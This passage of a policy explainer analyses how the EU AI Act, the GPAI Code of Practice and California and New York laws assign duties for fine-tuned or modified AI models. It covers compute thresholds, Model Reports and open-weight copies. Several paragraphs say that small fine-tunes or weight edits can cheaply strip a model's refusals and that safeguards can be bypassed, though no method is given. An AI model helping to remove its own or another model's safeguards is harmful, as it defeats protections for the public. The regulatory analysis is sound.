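Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which makes the threshold 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10<sup>22</sup> operations uses 0.1% of the threshold, so it doesn't become a provider. A company that uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations also stays below the threshold if it knows or can estimate the developer's training compute. If it can't, a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> applies, and the company exceeds it. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore expose its customers to additional duties.

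The pharmacy's supplier is far below the limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and the compute needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the supplier trained the model three times on 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, it would use 1.5 million tokens, or a ten-millionth of the original number. It would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third limit.

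A modifier that crosses the threshold must document its own changes, publish a summary of its training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

It isn't always clear who made the modification. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer may still control the weights. The European Commission says this control may matter and leaves the question to be decided case by case.

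### Does the compute threshold miss dangerous changes?

Compute measures the amount of training, not its effect on the model. Small training runs can greatly weaken a model's safeguards, and direct weight edits need almost no training compute. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals, publish the modified model and remain far below the compute threshold.

The European Commission says it uses compute anyway because modifiers can estimate it reasonably easily and a relative threshold treats small and large models alike. It also expects heavy modifications to change a model enough to justify new duties. It admits that few current modifications may meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking", and says it may change its approach as technology develops.

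A predictable threshold helps small companies. If any change in a model's safety could make the pharmacy's supplier a model provider, the supplier might need expensive tests just to find out whether the law applied to it. The threshold works well for deciding who has to write documentation but poorly for finding dangerous modifications, because the people most likely to remove safeguards deliberately can do so cheaply.

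The wording leaves some room to act against a small but dangerous modification. The threshold is only indicative, so a change that used little compute could still meet the general test if it greatly increased systemic risk. The guidelines also don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third threshold as the deciding test and says most fine-tuning will fall below it, and a modifier would reasonably rely on that.

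Responsibility is better placed with the original provider, who should assess how dangerous an open-weight model with systemic risk would be without its refusals before anyone can download it. The European Commission justifies placing duties on those who heavily modify a model partly by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the resulting change in systemic risk. This implies that a provider should foresee some smaller modifications. Published studies have shown for years that refusals can be removed easily, so their removal is clearly foreseeable.

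### The EU Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary, explains in more detail how providers can meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the chapter sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable.

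The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model and serious incidents. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and updated report before offering the changed version.

An accidental loss of safety is harder to handle, because a company that hasn't noticed it has no reason to update anything. The Code therefore also requires lighter tests at points the company defines in advance, such as after a set time or amount of further training. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months.

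The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences. The company must also have no reason to expect the new model to cause systemic harm in new ways, and must know of no difference, for example in the safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the company can skip both the six-monthly update and the evaluation by independent outside experts.

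These conditions are stricter than the general argument that similar models carry similar risks, because they cover safeguards as well as abilities. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. That difference would probably rule out the reduced duties for misuse risks, even if the two models were equally capable. But the company makes the comparison itself, and light tests can easily miss a rare failure.

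Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. The European Parliament and Council say such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

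Each of these larger developers must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough to count, as the law sets no threshold. This is more flexible than a fixed threshold. A sensible developer could include any measured loss of refusals, but a less careful one could choose a definition so narrow that small updates never qualify, even if their combined effect is large. Outsiders can at least criticise the definition, since it is public.

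New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian law.

California's law, like the EU's threshold, leaves out nearly all downstream modifiers. Someone who fine-tunes a frontier model with 10<sup>22</sup> operations has used far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>, so they do not have to publish a report. The EU's rules are more demanding for the original developer. They require continuous assessment of a model with systemic risk, whereas California requires a transparency report only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

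### When copies are public

Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model. If one turns out to give dangerous advice about a drug, several people can still reduce the harm:

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Test likely modifications before release, warn users and publish a correction | Change or recall downloaded copies |
| Downstream modifier | Correct its own version and tell its users | Reach people who copied it without leaving contact details |
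| Website that hosts the files | Remove the faulty version or add a warning | Delete copies elsewhere |
| Company that runs the model | Replace it, add a filter or stop the service | Protect users of other services |
| Public authority | Order a company to withdraw a system | Easily find people who run the model privately |

The pharmacy's supplier can best protect the pharmacy's customers because it controls the copy of the model they use. It can act quickly if its records show which model it started from.

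Under the AI Act, whoever develops a model and uploads it to a public site is the provider, and the European Commission does not assign that role to the site. A modifier who uploads a fine-tuned version usually isn't a provider either, because fine-tuning usually takes less compute than the threshold for becoming one. The Act exempts developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk from having to keep technical documentation and give it to companies that build on the model. They lose the exemption if they charge for the model or allow only non-commercial use. A company building on a free model may therefore have little official information about how the model was changed.

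From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material. It also applies to anyone who bypasses the safeguards to produce it, however little compute they use.

The law takes into account what an open-source developer can actually do. The developer's safeguards have to withstand only the foreseeable workarounds that don't need "significant technical modification". If people misuse the system anyway, the developer must take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system. It might have to publish a safer version, but it wouldn't have to recall copies it can't reach. The ban depends on what a system produces, so it can cover a modification that uses too little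 compute to meet the compute threshold. This approach works because the banned images are fairly easy to define. Lawmakers would find it much harder to define a model that has become too likely to answer dangerous questions.

### Who should carry the duty

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications, focusing on the EU and the UK, and on downstream modifiers.

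Governments could regulate the modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test for dangerous abilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on the people who create the new risk. But there are many of them, from individuals to large companies, and they may know too little about the original model to test it properly. Strict rules could also discourage harmless work, particularly by small firms. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such rules to modifiers who could raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

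Governments could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting what modifiers can do. Original developers are far fewer than modifiers and have more money and expertise. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can screen the training data and test the result. But it can't anticipate every modification, and it might block useful ones to protect itself.

Governments could also publish voluntary guidance or clarify when modifiers must pay for harm they cause, without passing new regulation. This would burden small firms least, but may not be enough to prevent serious harm. Compensation comes only after someone has been hurt, and an individual who publishes a dangerous model may be unable to pay.

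Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and some binding duties for original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor the field and be ready to add narrow rules for modifiers. Regulating developers first is reasonable because the few large ones are easier to supervise. This approach is weakest for open-weight models, because their developers lose control of them on release. Before release, those developers can still make misuse harder, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish the weights. The case for regulating modifiers directly is strongest when someone deliberately strips the safeguards from a highly capable model and distributes it.

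CERRE focuses more on when a change should trigger duties than on who should have them. In six recommendations, it asks for guidelines with worked examples, a clearer limit for changes of purpose, and rules for agents that take on high-risk tasks by themselves. It also asks for clarity on when testing with real users counts as a release, what information companies must share, and how the AI Act fits with other product laws.

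CERRE's recommendation on sharing information is that the guidelines specify which documents and forms of technical access the original provider should normally offer, because modifiers may lack the knowledge to assess their own changes. Williams and colleagues identify the same problem. CERRE also notes that the Act doesn't appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. Such a duty would help a great deal if the original model later turned out to be faulty, because its provider would know whom to warn.

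CERRE argues that routine updates should normally not need a new conformity assessment, since the cost could discourage companies from improving their systems. Several companies that would benefit from fewer assessments, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the series that includes the paper, though CERRE states that its research is independent. The argument is sound for most updates, but a series of updates that each cause a small loss can together cause a large one.

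CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. The check should compare the current version with the last fully assessed one, as in ordinary testing. CERRE cautions that the benefit has to justify the extra work. For a system that gives medical advice, the benefit probably does, since a careful supplier should be making the same comparison anyway.
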